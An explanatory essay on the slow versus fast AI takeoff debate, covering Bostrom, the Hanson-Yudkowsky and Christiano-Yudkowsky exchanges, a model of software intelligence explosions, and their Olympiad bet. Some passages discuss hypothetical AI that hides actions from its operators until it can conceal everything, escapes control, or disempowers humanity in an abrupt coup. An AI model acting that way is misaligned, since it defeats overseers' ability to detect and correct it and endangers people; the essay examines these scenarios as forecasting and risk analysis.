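# How the slow-takeoff and fast-takeoff camps came to expect rapid change once AI research is automated

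## What slow and fast takeoff mean, and what automated AI research adds

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one", in the words of the forecasting research group AI Impacts (*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, 2020). The group notes that the criteria for when this has happened are usually ambiguous.

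People who study the risks of advanced AI have disagreed for years about how it will develop. On the continuous, or "slow takeoff", view, AI's abilities and effects grow smoothly, so slightly weaker systems with nearly as much effect come before the most powerful ones. On the discontinuity, or "fast takeoff", view, AI's power jumps after it crosses some threshold, and its earlier effects give little warning. Many holders of the continuous view now also expect very rapid change, over months to a few years, once AI does all the work of AI research. This may partly be a concession, but the continuous view never ruled out rapid change, which the labels "slow" and "fast" make easy to miss.

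The best-known use of "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers in *Superintelligence* (2014) how long a machine will take to get from roughly human level to radical superintelligence. As Katja Grace (2014) summarizes in her reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom chose these lengths based on how people could respond. Institutions can react over decades, and engineers can test each slightly stronger system, but nobody outside the leading project can do much in a few days.

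Other writers define takeoff differently. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on an online forum where much of this debate took place, defines the end of takeoff as the point when an AI is superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization. It defines a "soft" takeoff as one that takes years or decades, which overlaps Bostrom's moderate and slow categories. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year, a definition that doesn't refer to human-level AI. A six-month transition from human-level AI to superintelligence is therefore moderate for Bostrom, but it could still be part of a slow takeoff for Christiano if weaker AI had already doubled world output in four years.

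### Date, duration and smoothness

"Slow" and "fast" can refer to at least three things. The first is the date at which AI reaches a given level; forecasts of that date are called timelines. The second is how long takeoff lasts once it has begun. The third is smoothness, meaning whether AI's abilities climb steadily or leap. These can combine in almost any way. For example, a person can expect a sudden takeoff next week, or a gradual one between 2150 and 2200. Smooth change can also be very fast. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is close in height to its neighbours.

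A smooth path can reach a given level of AI earlier than a sudden one, which is the opposite of what "slow" suggests. Suppose that building AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, takes 20 units of research, and that human researchers alone complete one unit a year. On the sudden path, AI doesn't help with research until the last unit is finished, so AGI arrives in year 20. On the smooth path, the first eight units also take eight years. Then AI assistants raise the pace to 1.5 units a year for the next six units (four years), to 2 a year for the following four (two years) and to 4 a year for the last two (half a year). AGI arrives after 14.5 years, five and a half years sooner than on the sudden path, and AI speeds up research for the last six and a half of those years.

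*gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* (2022), a post on the same forum, makes the general argument that, for any fixed difficulty of AGI, useful early systems speed up AI research directly, attract money and talent, and free workers from other jobs to work on AI.

The argument depends heavily on holding difficulty fixed, as commenters on the post pointed out. If the sudden world already spends as much on research as anyone can usefully spend, extra money in the smooth world won't speed up research, though help from the AI systems themselves might. A more serious objection is that the two worlds may not be equally difficult. Suppose both are about halfway to AGI in year 10, and researchers in the sudden one then happen on an insight that makes the remaining work unnecessary. That world now reaches AGI more than four years before the smooth one. A defender of the post can correctly reply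 that AGI was easier in that world. But many people hold the discontinuity view because they suspect that such an insight exists. They expect suddenness and low difficulty to occur together, so a comparison at equal difficulty can't tell them which camp should have the shorter timelines. The example shows only that a smooth takeoff is not by itself a reason to expect AGI later.

Raemon (2024), a LessWrong writer, argued in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that the vocabulary was misleading. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. Christiano, who popularized the term, happened to expect both smoother progress and longer timelines, so the two ideas became associated. Raemon thought the confusion had wasted a great deal of time on LessWrong and would mislead policymakers, who would hear "slow" and conclude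 that they had years to spare. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard", and thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" had too many syllables to catch on.

One commenter took "fast" to refer to the slope of the curve, and the old terms make sense on that reading. The complaint about dates still seems right, because a term that needs explaining will reach policymakers without its explanation. But the proposed replacement, "smooth", doesn't specify whether the climb takes ten years or ten months, and duration is what has come to look most alarming about the continuous view.

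### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

The argument took its modern form in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The posts fill most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" meant the outcome Yudkowsky thought likely, in which a single AI project would go from unremarkable to far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky expected the decisive moment to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, because it could then improve the intelligence it was using to make the improvements.

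Hanson answered with the story of an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the results to itself until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It had an early lead and an unusually tight loop of self-improvement, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools never made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and asked why a small team of AI minds should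 succeed where Engelbart's team had not.

Yudkowsky's reply focused on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not convinced that AI systems would have more of this kind of cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

Engelbart's case bears less on fully automated research than Hanson wanted. The mouse and the hypertext system sped up some of the team's tasks but didn't change the people doing the thinking. The case is much better evidence about partial automation, where the remaining human steps hold back the rest. Hanson's other point, that progress depends on many contributors and leaks between them, still applies under full automation, because it concerns the main disagreement in the debate, whether one project can get far ahead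 of the rest of the world. Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, warns against reading Hanson as a believer in slow growth, because Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double on a timescale of months.

Hanson expected uploaded human brains to come first, which seemed a bit weird by the time Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* appeared in 2022. From 2018 the main defender of the continuous view was Christiano, who shared Hanson's doubt about sudden leaps by one project but did not rely on uploaded brains. Alexander describes two schools in the later dispute. One, based at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, expected the rise of AI to be gradual, spread across many actors and potentially survivable. The other, at MIRI, expected it to be sudden, concentrated in one system and catastrophic.

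### The feedback loop

Both camps had to deal with the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Bostrom expressed this as an equation in which the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimization power (the effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it further). He used the term "crossover" for the point at which most of that effort starts to come from the system itself.

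Grace, who found Bostrom's argument for a fairly quick takeoff unconvincing, worked out how far ordinary companies are from crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working time searching, Google saves 0.05% of its work time and its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Such a weak feedback loop has almost no effect, and feedback matters only when a project supplies most of its own inputs, which Grace found hard to imagine.

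Full automation of AI research, the point at which AI does all the cognitive work of improving AI, makes it easier to imagine, at least for one kind of input. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine what would follow if the stock of chips stayed fixed after that point. They use "software" for nearly everything in an AI system apart from the hardware: its architecture, the training algorithm, the methods for getting good data, and the programs around the model that let it use tools or work in teams.

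The loop starts with the chips used to train a model. Training takes far more computation than running one copy of the model, so the same chips can afterwards run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. If those copies work on AI software, they find ways to get the same performance from less computation, or better performance from the same computation. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or better ones, which look for the next improvement.

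The first such systems might be expensive to run. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. But running costs fall as software improves, so high costs are more likely to delay the loop than prevent it.

Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, which works against the loop. Eth and Davidson include both effects in a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. Whether progress speeds up depends on how fast the number of papers needed for each doubling rises.

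| Papers needed for each successive doubling | Months each doubling takes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress fades |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress accelerates |

Improvements get harder to find in every row, but in the last row the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The infinite series of doublings would then take eight months in total, at which point the arithmetic gives infinite progress. In reality the doublings must slow at some level, because there is a limit to how good an algorithm a finite number of chips can run. Eth and Davidson call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion.

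Outside the toy model, a single number replaces the table. The returns to research, written r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research ever done on the problem. Efficiency here also has to include gains in capability, so Eth and Davidson count a capability gain as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

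The threshold is r = 1 because each doubling of software also doubles the AI workforce. If r is exactly 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last but has twice as many researchers, so it takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling needs less than twice the research, so it takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling needs more than twice the research, so it takes longer than the last and progress slows.

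Let R be cumulative research and S the level of software. By the definition of r, S is proportional to Rʳ. If all research is automated and the number of chips is fixed, new research arrives at a rate proportional to S, and so to Rʳ. Dividing this rate by R gives the percentage growth rate of research, which is proportional to Rʳ⁻¹. As R increases, this growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

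Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days if r is 0.7, and 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days if r is 3. Even with r at 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. That is roughly how much leading AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, including the gains from extra chips. So the first year could be very eventful even if r is below 1 and progress is slowing.

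In 2008, Yudkowsky made much the same point about the feedback loop without using r. He argued that a process that feeds on its own output should either peter out or explode, and that a gentle climb would require an improbably exact law of diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson agree that r is very unlikely to equal 1 by chance. But they suggest that people might keep progress near that point by putting up barriers when it seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns as COVID infection rates rose and fell.

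Their account assumes only ordinary improvements in software, each helping to produce the next. Unlike Yudkowsky's, it involves no discontinuity, so someone who rejects every argument for one can accept the whole mechanism.

The speed of the process depends on more than r. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden also consider the initial speed-up from automation, the distance between the first automated researchers and the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to adding researchers in parallel. Ten researchers working for a month usually achieve less than one working for ten months, and this brings both the accelerating and the fading curves closer to exponential.

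The threshold at 1 also holds only if nothing apart from researchers is scarce. AI researchers need computation to run experiments as well as to think, and each new model takes time to train. Either could become a bottleneck that limits the gain from adding more researchers. If experiments on a fixed stock of chips become the bottleneck, doubling the number of AI researchers no longer doubles the research, and progress may not accelerate even if r is above 1.

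## The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2018 to 2022

Eth and Davidson start their account at full automation, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly about the years before it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected weaker AI to change the world drastically before anyone built superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky expected the world to look fairly ordinary until shortly before it ended.

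### The 2018 essay

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff was whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. World output now grows 3 or 4% a year, which doubles it roughly every twenty years. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. So growth can speed up enormously in a slow takeoff, as long as each doubling takes at least about a quarter as long as the one before it.

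Christiano also expected AI that could push economic growth to 50% a year to arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI that could push it to 100%. At 50% a year, output doubles in under two years, so the "slow" forecast always included a few years of extreme change.

Christiano argued that someone will build a slightly worse AGI first, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that this slightly worse AGI would have nearly as much effect on growth and military power. He thought this pattern had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also gave an economic reason to expect it. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much and training an AI that merely transforms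 the world.

Most of the essay considers reasons to expect a jump anyway. AGI might need some secret ingredient, AI might improve abruptly once it becomes general enough to learn anything, or powerful AI might be much quicker to deploy than today's. Christiano usually answered that an intermediate system would come first. For example, AI that takes a moderate time to deploy should come between AI that is slow to deploy and AI that is fast to deploy. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, to which Christiano pointed readers, similarly concluded that none of the arguments it reviewed raised the chance of a large discontinuity above the very low rate for technologies in general.

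One possible jump comes from automation itself. Suppose AI does 99 of the 100 steps in a research project almost instantly, and a person takes a week over the last one. The project then takes at least a week. If a new AI does the last step in a minute, the project suddenly runs about ten thousand times as fast. Someone who imagines automation this way will expect an explosion when AI takes over the last human task.

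Christiano replied that people will not be a sharp bottleneck when they leave the process. Some earlier AI could also have done the last step in a minute, though less well, and a team would have used it once the extra speed was worth the loss of quality. By the time people drop out altogether, they are only modestly improving work that AI could finish without them, so their departure changes little.

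This argument works if AI can do the last step badly before it can do it well, and if the project can survive a badly done step, but neither is guaranteed. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that it was a poor description of how horses left transport or how humans left competitive Go, though he also thought the point had little to do with his own view. Christiano conceded a related exception in the same conversation. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

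### Does a slightly worse AI have slightly less effect?

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the essay on 14 September 2021 in a Discord server, as *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* records. Yudkowsky first went through the essay section by section, typing his objections as he read.

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but thought this had no bearing on what would happen. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical at the University of Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical. Looking back, one can nearly always find a precursor with 95% of the technology. Christiano needed a precursor with something like 95% of the effect, or even 10%, and Yudkowsky thought there had been few in history. For example, no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

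Yudkowsky also thought that a smooth rise in ability could produce an abrupt change in behaviour. An AI that wants to act against its operators would do nothing while it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, because they would catch it, but it would act once it could hide everything. A small improvement in ability would then change its behaviour without warning the operators. Christiano's premise about economic value doesn't cover this case, because the AI has a reason to withhold exactly the effects that would have alerted people.

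The best-documented jump they discussed was in the game of Go. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress the same improvement would have needed, and Christiano made a similar calculation for Go on 21 September. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was sixteen years of progress in about five, or eleven years ahead of schedule. Better hardware during play explained at least two of those years, and ratings based on a program's games against itself tend to exaggerate differences. Christiano had first estimated the lead at about five years, but after the calculation he settled on ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

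Christiano did not think the Go result carried over to AGI. Very few people had been trying to build strong Go programs, and a well-funded team can leap ahead in a neglected field, but he did not expect AGI to be neglected. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and development. He expected spending to reach trillions, by which point the easy improvements would already have been made. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

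Yudkowsky replied that large advances often happen where investment is thin, even inside rich industries. The Wright brothers' aircraft accounted for a tiny share of all spending on vehicles. He thought the AI that ends the world might likewise be an odd prototype at the edge of a trillion-dollar industry, and that one company might spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Christiano's forecast seemed to him to require that everyone already knows the path to AGI and is investing in it sensibly, which he thought was possible but saw no reason to assume. Even if AGI did come from the most crowded part of the industry, he still expected the resulting systems to behave in abrupt and fatal ways.

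Christiano and Yudkowsky both accepted that Go showed a decade's lead was possible when few people were competing, so the example couldn't settle their dispute. They disagreed about whether the decisive work on AGI would happen in the crowded part of the field. By 2021 Christiano at least had a trend on his side, because language models were improving fairly predictably as companies spent more on them.

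### Chimps and humans

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. They share nearly all of their evolutionary history, yet only humans build nuclear plants. By this argument, if an AI slightly worse than AGI resembles a chimpanzee, it will be almost useless, and AI will have little effect on the world before AGI arrives.

Christiano answered that evolution did not optimize for usefulness in that sense. Natural selection optimizes for reproductive success, which changed gradually. The ability to run a technological civilization was a side effect, and a side effect can change suddenly even when the trait being optimized changes gradually. He argued that AI companies will optimize for usefulness directly, so it should increase steadily.

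Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. It gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution but doesn't establish that it will. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, yet at some point on the way to humans, a small change in design produced a huge number of abilities at once. People who had only needed to chip hand axes and outwit each other turned out to be able to do nuclear physics. So designs with that property exist, and AI developers might find one before weaker designs have spread through the economy.

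A week later the two of them and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to work out what had changed in the brain. Christiano thought it was mostly size, along with the structural changes that usually accompany size. He noted that the brains of primates and birds had been growing unusually fast long before humans appeared, which suggests that whatever made humans special was already under way in chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thought size could not be the main story, because elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours. If extra brain tissue were enough, he argued, large dinosaurs could have supported it more easily than any ape. He concluded that hominids must have had better algorithms, which made each additional neuron more useful.

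Cotra pointed out that this was an argument for a major improvement in algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, not one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require the later improvement in the same way.

That weakens the analogy a good deal. If the important changes came early and the last few million years mostly added more of the same, the AI equivalent would be a few early breakthroughs followed by a long period of scaling up, which is the pattern Christiano said he expected. The case still shows that ability can grow for a long time with little visible effect, as it had in hominids by a million years ago. Yudkowsky offered a test of the algorithm question that didn't depend on fossils. If systems like GPT-3 stopped improving and needed a new architecture to get much further, he would count that as evidence that humans differ in kind from their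 common ancestor with chimpanzees.

### Regulation and the usefulness of GDP

Christiano's definition requires AI to have a visible effect on world output, and Yudkowsky doubted that it could. He argued that drug companies can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the remaining time getting permission to sell it. AI that could build houses or translate perfectly would likewise run into government restrictions on house-building and migration. In his view, AI would have little effect on such an economy until it was clever enough to get around the rules altogether. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

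Christiano answered with a list of things that people are mostly free to make: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some countries might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Cotra added that AI could bring huge gains in areas that customers and regulators don't see, such as chip design and shipping logistics. Both considered housing and healthcare irrelevant, since nobody expects explosive growth to start there.

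Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He had never thought world output very relevant, but he said that AI working throughout the chip supply chain, with no other bottleneck, would be a much more substantial part of a fast takeoff than he usually pictured. If computing hardware made up 2.5% of world output and its production then quadrupled, total output would rise by less than a tenth, but four times as many chips would be available for AI. So a large change in chip supply, which Yudkowsky cared about, could look minor in world output, the measure Christiano chose.

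Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who took part in many of these discussions, objected more generally to defining either timelines or takeoff speeds by economic growth. He argued that AI could bring the world to a point of no return well before or well after output accelerates, and that before was more likely. A group that gained control of the most powerful AI systems, or a system that escaped control itself, might determine the future while growth figures still looked normal. Growth is also an unreliable measure because a new technology can lower measured productivity at first, and growth can reach 10% merely because the previous year was a recession.

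Christiano chose output as a proxy for other large effects, including military ones, and Kokotajlo objects that output may change last. That seems right as a criticism of the definition. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the definition gives an answer only if dismantling the solar system counts as a year of very high growth, and by then no one would be alive. The definition is more useful as a forecast, because a four-year doubling of output would be unmistakable. It would also not feel slow to people living through it, since growth would have to rise about fivefold from its present rate, which it had not begun to do by late 2026.

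Christiano said he had set his threshold for a fast takeoff roughly so that no plausible historical record would break it. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output going back to prehistory for any case in which output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two, between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around the time people took up farming. The early figures are very rough, because they combine many estimates of population and assume that output per person stayed about constant. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong about the precedent. He suspected that better data would make the accelerations look less sharp, but agreed that a fourfold jump would not look outlandish. A fast takeoff by his definition would then resemble the arrival of agriculture, but happen about ten thousand times faster.

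### The nuclear pile

Christiano applied the same argument to self-improvement, saying that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. The reaction dies away if the factor is 0.999 and grows if it is 1.001, although the two piles are almost identical.

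After ten thousand generations, a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 leaves about one neutron for every 22,000 at the start, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 22,000 for every one. If AI self-improvement works like this, a mediocre self-improver may achieve little, while a slightly better one may set off runaway improvement. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre system might come a month, or possibly an hour, before the great one, and that the difference mattered little.

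The nuclear pile analogy is a good reply to the claim that small changes in a system always produce small changes in results, but it is much less informative about speed. Just above the threshold, each generation of neutrons is only 0.1% larger than the last, and the pile runs away quickly because a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. For AI, the equivalent of that generation time is how long one system needs to help produce a better one. If that takes months, an AI research effort that has just crossed the threshold will grow slowly for a long while. The same is true when r is slightly above 1.

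Christiano called the threshold models "bonkers" and proposed asking instead how long a given AI system would take to improve itself explosively with no human help. He expected that time to fall smoothly, perhaps halving each year, so an AI that could do it in two years would arrive years before one that could do it in two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first but disagreed about the length of the gap. As Cotra put it, both thought the time was infinite for early systems, but Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and decline from there.

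### Twelve, six and three months

In the September conversation, Christiano said the milestone he cared about was the point at which AI doubles the output of the whole field of AI research, people and machines together. He meant actual output, after all the delays that slow research in practice. After that, he said, the pace might double again in only six months, then in three. He later summarized this as doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months.

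The series comes from assuming that every doubling of research speed takes the same amount of research. If the first doubling takes the field twelve months, the field then works twice as fast and finishes the second in six. It then works four times as fast and finishes the third in three. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, approaches 24 months. By the fifth doubling, 23¼ months have passed and research is running at 32 times its original speed. Infinitely many more doublings would then have to happen in the last three weeks, which is impossible.

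The series leaves out diminishing returns, which Eth and Davidson measure with r. If r is constant, each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. The field works twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. It would take exactly half as long only if r were infinite. The table keeps Christiano's first step of twelve months and changes only r.

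| Returns to research (r) | Months for the first four doublings | Total for the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| No diminishing returns (Christiano's series) | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 months |
| 3 | 12, 7.6, 4.8, 3 | about 32 months |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | about 41 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | no limit |

The two-year total is therefore a lower bound for a process that begins with a twelve-month doubling. Moderately diminishing returns lengthen the process by a year or so, and returns (r) near 1 lengthen it far more. Christiano offered the series as a sketch, and in 2021 nobody in the conversation had an estimate of r to use in it.

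Christiano expected AI output in any kind of work to rise until it was comparable with human output. The time from that point to takeoff would be about as long as AI systems were then taking to become twice as useful, which he put at "~1 year rather than weeks". He thought it made no sense that AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, because it could overtake them as soon as it was about as fast as they were.

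In the later conversation, Christiano sketched the fastest takeoff he found plausible. AI and human researchers would be perfect substitutes, and AI would have had no effect on the physical economy beforehand. Output would double every year until AI took over the research, then in six months, then in three. Physical effects would come essentially after what he called the "software-only singularity". This closely resembles the software intelligence explosion that Eth and Davidson analysed in 2025. In 2021 Christiano considered it coherent but rather unlikely. He expected people and AI working together to stay ahead of AI alone for longer, and AI to have changed hardware production by then.

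Cotra noted that Yudkowsky had previously said the move from subhuman to superhuman AI could take two hours if it happened in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or a couple of years if it resembled the scaling up of AlphaGo. Christiano expected it to take roughly a couple of years. They disagreed about what the world would have seen by then and whether research speed could be plotted at all, and Yudkowsky did not put the disagreement in terms of a date or a doubling time. When Christiano asked whether they could at least measure the pace of AI progress, Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know what would go on the vertical axis.

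When Christiano spoke of AI doing all of the AI research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, "hence doesn't happen", though he didn't want to be very definite before he understood what Christiano meant. The remark follows from the rest of his view. He expected the first dangerous system to be a prototype that nobody had used to automate much research, because earlier versions weren't good enough or large companies had been slow to adopt them. In his view, an AI able to do every part of the research would already have the general ability he feared, and could improve itself, conceal this and act long before laboratories had handed over the last of their work. Christiano expected people to direct automation for a few years and be able to learn from it, while Yudkowsky expected the danger to come before automation had got far.

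### Probabilities and the 2022 post

Christiano was the main defender of the continuous view, but he was not certain of it. During the online discussion that followed, he put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%, and the chance of the stranger kind of world Yudkowsky imagined at 10 to 20%. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the first figure as about a third.

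In a summary Yudkowsky endorsed, his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger explained why Yudkowsky thought a four-year doubling was far less than 30% likely to come first. For that to happen, developers would have to build AI strong enough to double the economy but too weak to lead to superintelligence within four years. Companies would also have to use it across a wide range of industries, and regulators would have to let them. These conditions weaken the case for a slow takeoff less than they seem to, because they aren't independent. AI that could add 15 percentage points to annual growth would give companies and governments strong reasons to use it. Kokotajlo leaned towards Yudkowsky's view, putting the probability of a fast takeoff at 70% in the ordinary sense and about 85% by Christiano's output definition.

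*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, June 2022) responded to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons for expecting AI to destroy humanity. Among his points of agreement, Christiano wrote that most intellectuals greatly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a "large impact on the world" to producing an "unrecognizably transformed world". He expected this to take years rather than decades, and saw "a real chance that it's months". He also wrote that AI could go from doing a tiny minority of all intellectual work to doing a large majority over a few years, and that probably no technical hurdle near human level would slow it down.

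One reader took these as forecasts of when AI would arrive. Christiano replied that he meant the interval between two stages. The first was something like AI raising world output by 10% or automating a significant share of knowledge work, and the second was a singularity, or an economy doubling every one or two years. His timelines were much longer, with about a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Kokotajlo thought the two kinds of forecast were connected, and told Christiano that if he raised his 2030 figure to 50% he would also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments and fewer useful warnings. That is plausible, since a shorter wait leaves less time for weak AI to spread through the economy. But Kokotajlo's claim is about how the world would respond, and progress could be smooth and equally steep whether it came in 2028 or 2045.

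Christiano also agreed with Yudkowsky that AI systems might disempower humanity in an abrupt "coup", with little opportunity to resist. He thought AI might go from working only on research to controlling everything, including armies of robots, in less than a year. He thereby conceded much of Yudkowsky's point about concealment, because a smooth rise in ability does not guarantee a gradual loss of control.

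The disagreements in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* concern what comes before that. Christiano denied that being "smart enough to improve itself" is a crucial threshold. He expected AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, and to get gradually better at it. He found Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds much less plausible than those about takeoff speed. Christiano argued that AI would be suggesting ideas, spotting problems in them and proposing changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could double the pace, it could also greatly speed up alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Self-improvement would then shorten the time available but increase the useful work done in it.

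Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought the final period could be short. In practical terms, they disagreed mainly about what help researchers would have when it began. Christiano expected them to have capable AI assistants and several years of experience with weaker systems. Yudkowsky expected little of either, and if he is right, a two-year transition is hardly better than a two-week one.

### The Olympiad bet

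The two had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept describing past events as surprising to people like him without forecasting new ones. Yudkowsky said that their accounts looked alike until near the end, because both could extrapolate straight trend lines. They came close to a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, which Christiano thought very likely. Yudkowsky could win such a bet only after the end of the world, but he would have counted growth clearly due to AI as a sign that Christiano was right.

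Christiano and Yudkowsky also made forecasts on a nearer-term question, when AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual competition in which school students try to solve six hard problems over two days. Yudkowsky suspected that theorem-proving programs had a lot of unused potential and might improve suddenly once someone found the right method, as game-playing programs had with AlphaGo. He put the chance of AI being able to win gold by the end of 2025 at 16% or more. Christiano first gave 1% for 2024, then raised it to about 2%, and gave under 4% for the end of 2025.

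Christiano raised his figure after studying past problems and the scores needed for a medal. He published the final terms, covering the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance of a gold medal for an AI built before the competition it was tested on, and a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years. Yudkowsky stayed above 16% on the medal. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* later had a discrepancy between "by the end of 2025" and "before the 2025 Olympiad". Christiano explained there that he had been predicting the second, stricter condition.

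Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility, measured in bits, with one bit doubling the weight an observer should give to one forecaster relative to the other. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If it didn't, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano said a gold medal would be significant evidence that powerful AI was closer, perhaps enough to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

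Yudkowsky won the bet, as both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025). The Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI had not entered and tested its own model on the same problems. Both systems scored 35 out of 42, fully solving problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6 (Willison, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). Christiano had given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither of these systems solved it. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* had expected the hardest problem to be easier than a gold medal.

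The result is fair but modest evidence that Christiano underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. A two-to-one ratio from a single event should not change anyone's view much, and even Yudkowsky's stated minimum probability was only about one in six. The result is weak evidence on whether progress was smooth. Christiano had said when they first discussed it that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact, and that his forecast didn't come from extending a reliable trend. Yudkowsky had imagined a run of shocking headlines, with AI beating the Olympiad a year after the first. But an AI system had reached silver-medal standard a year before the gold medals.

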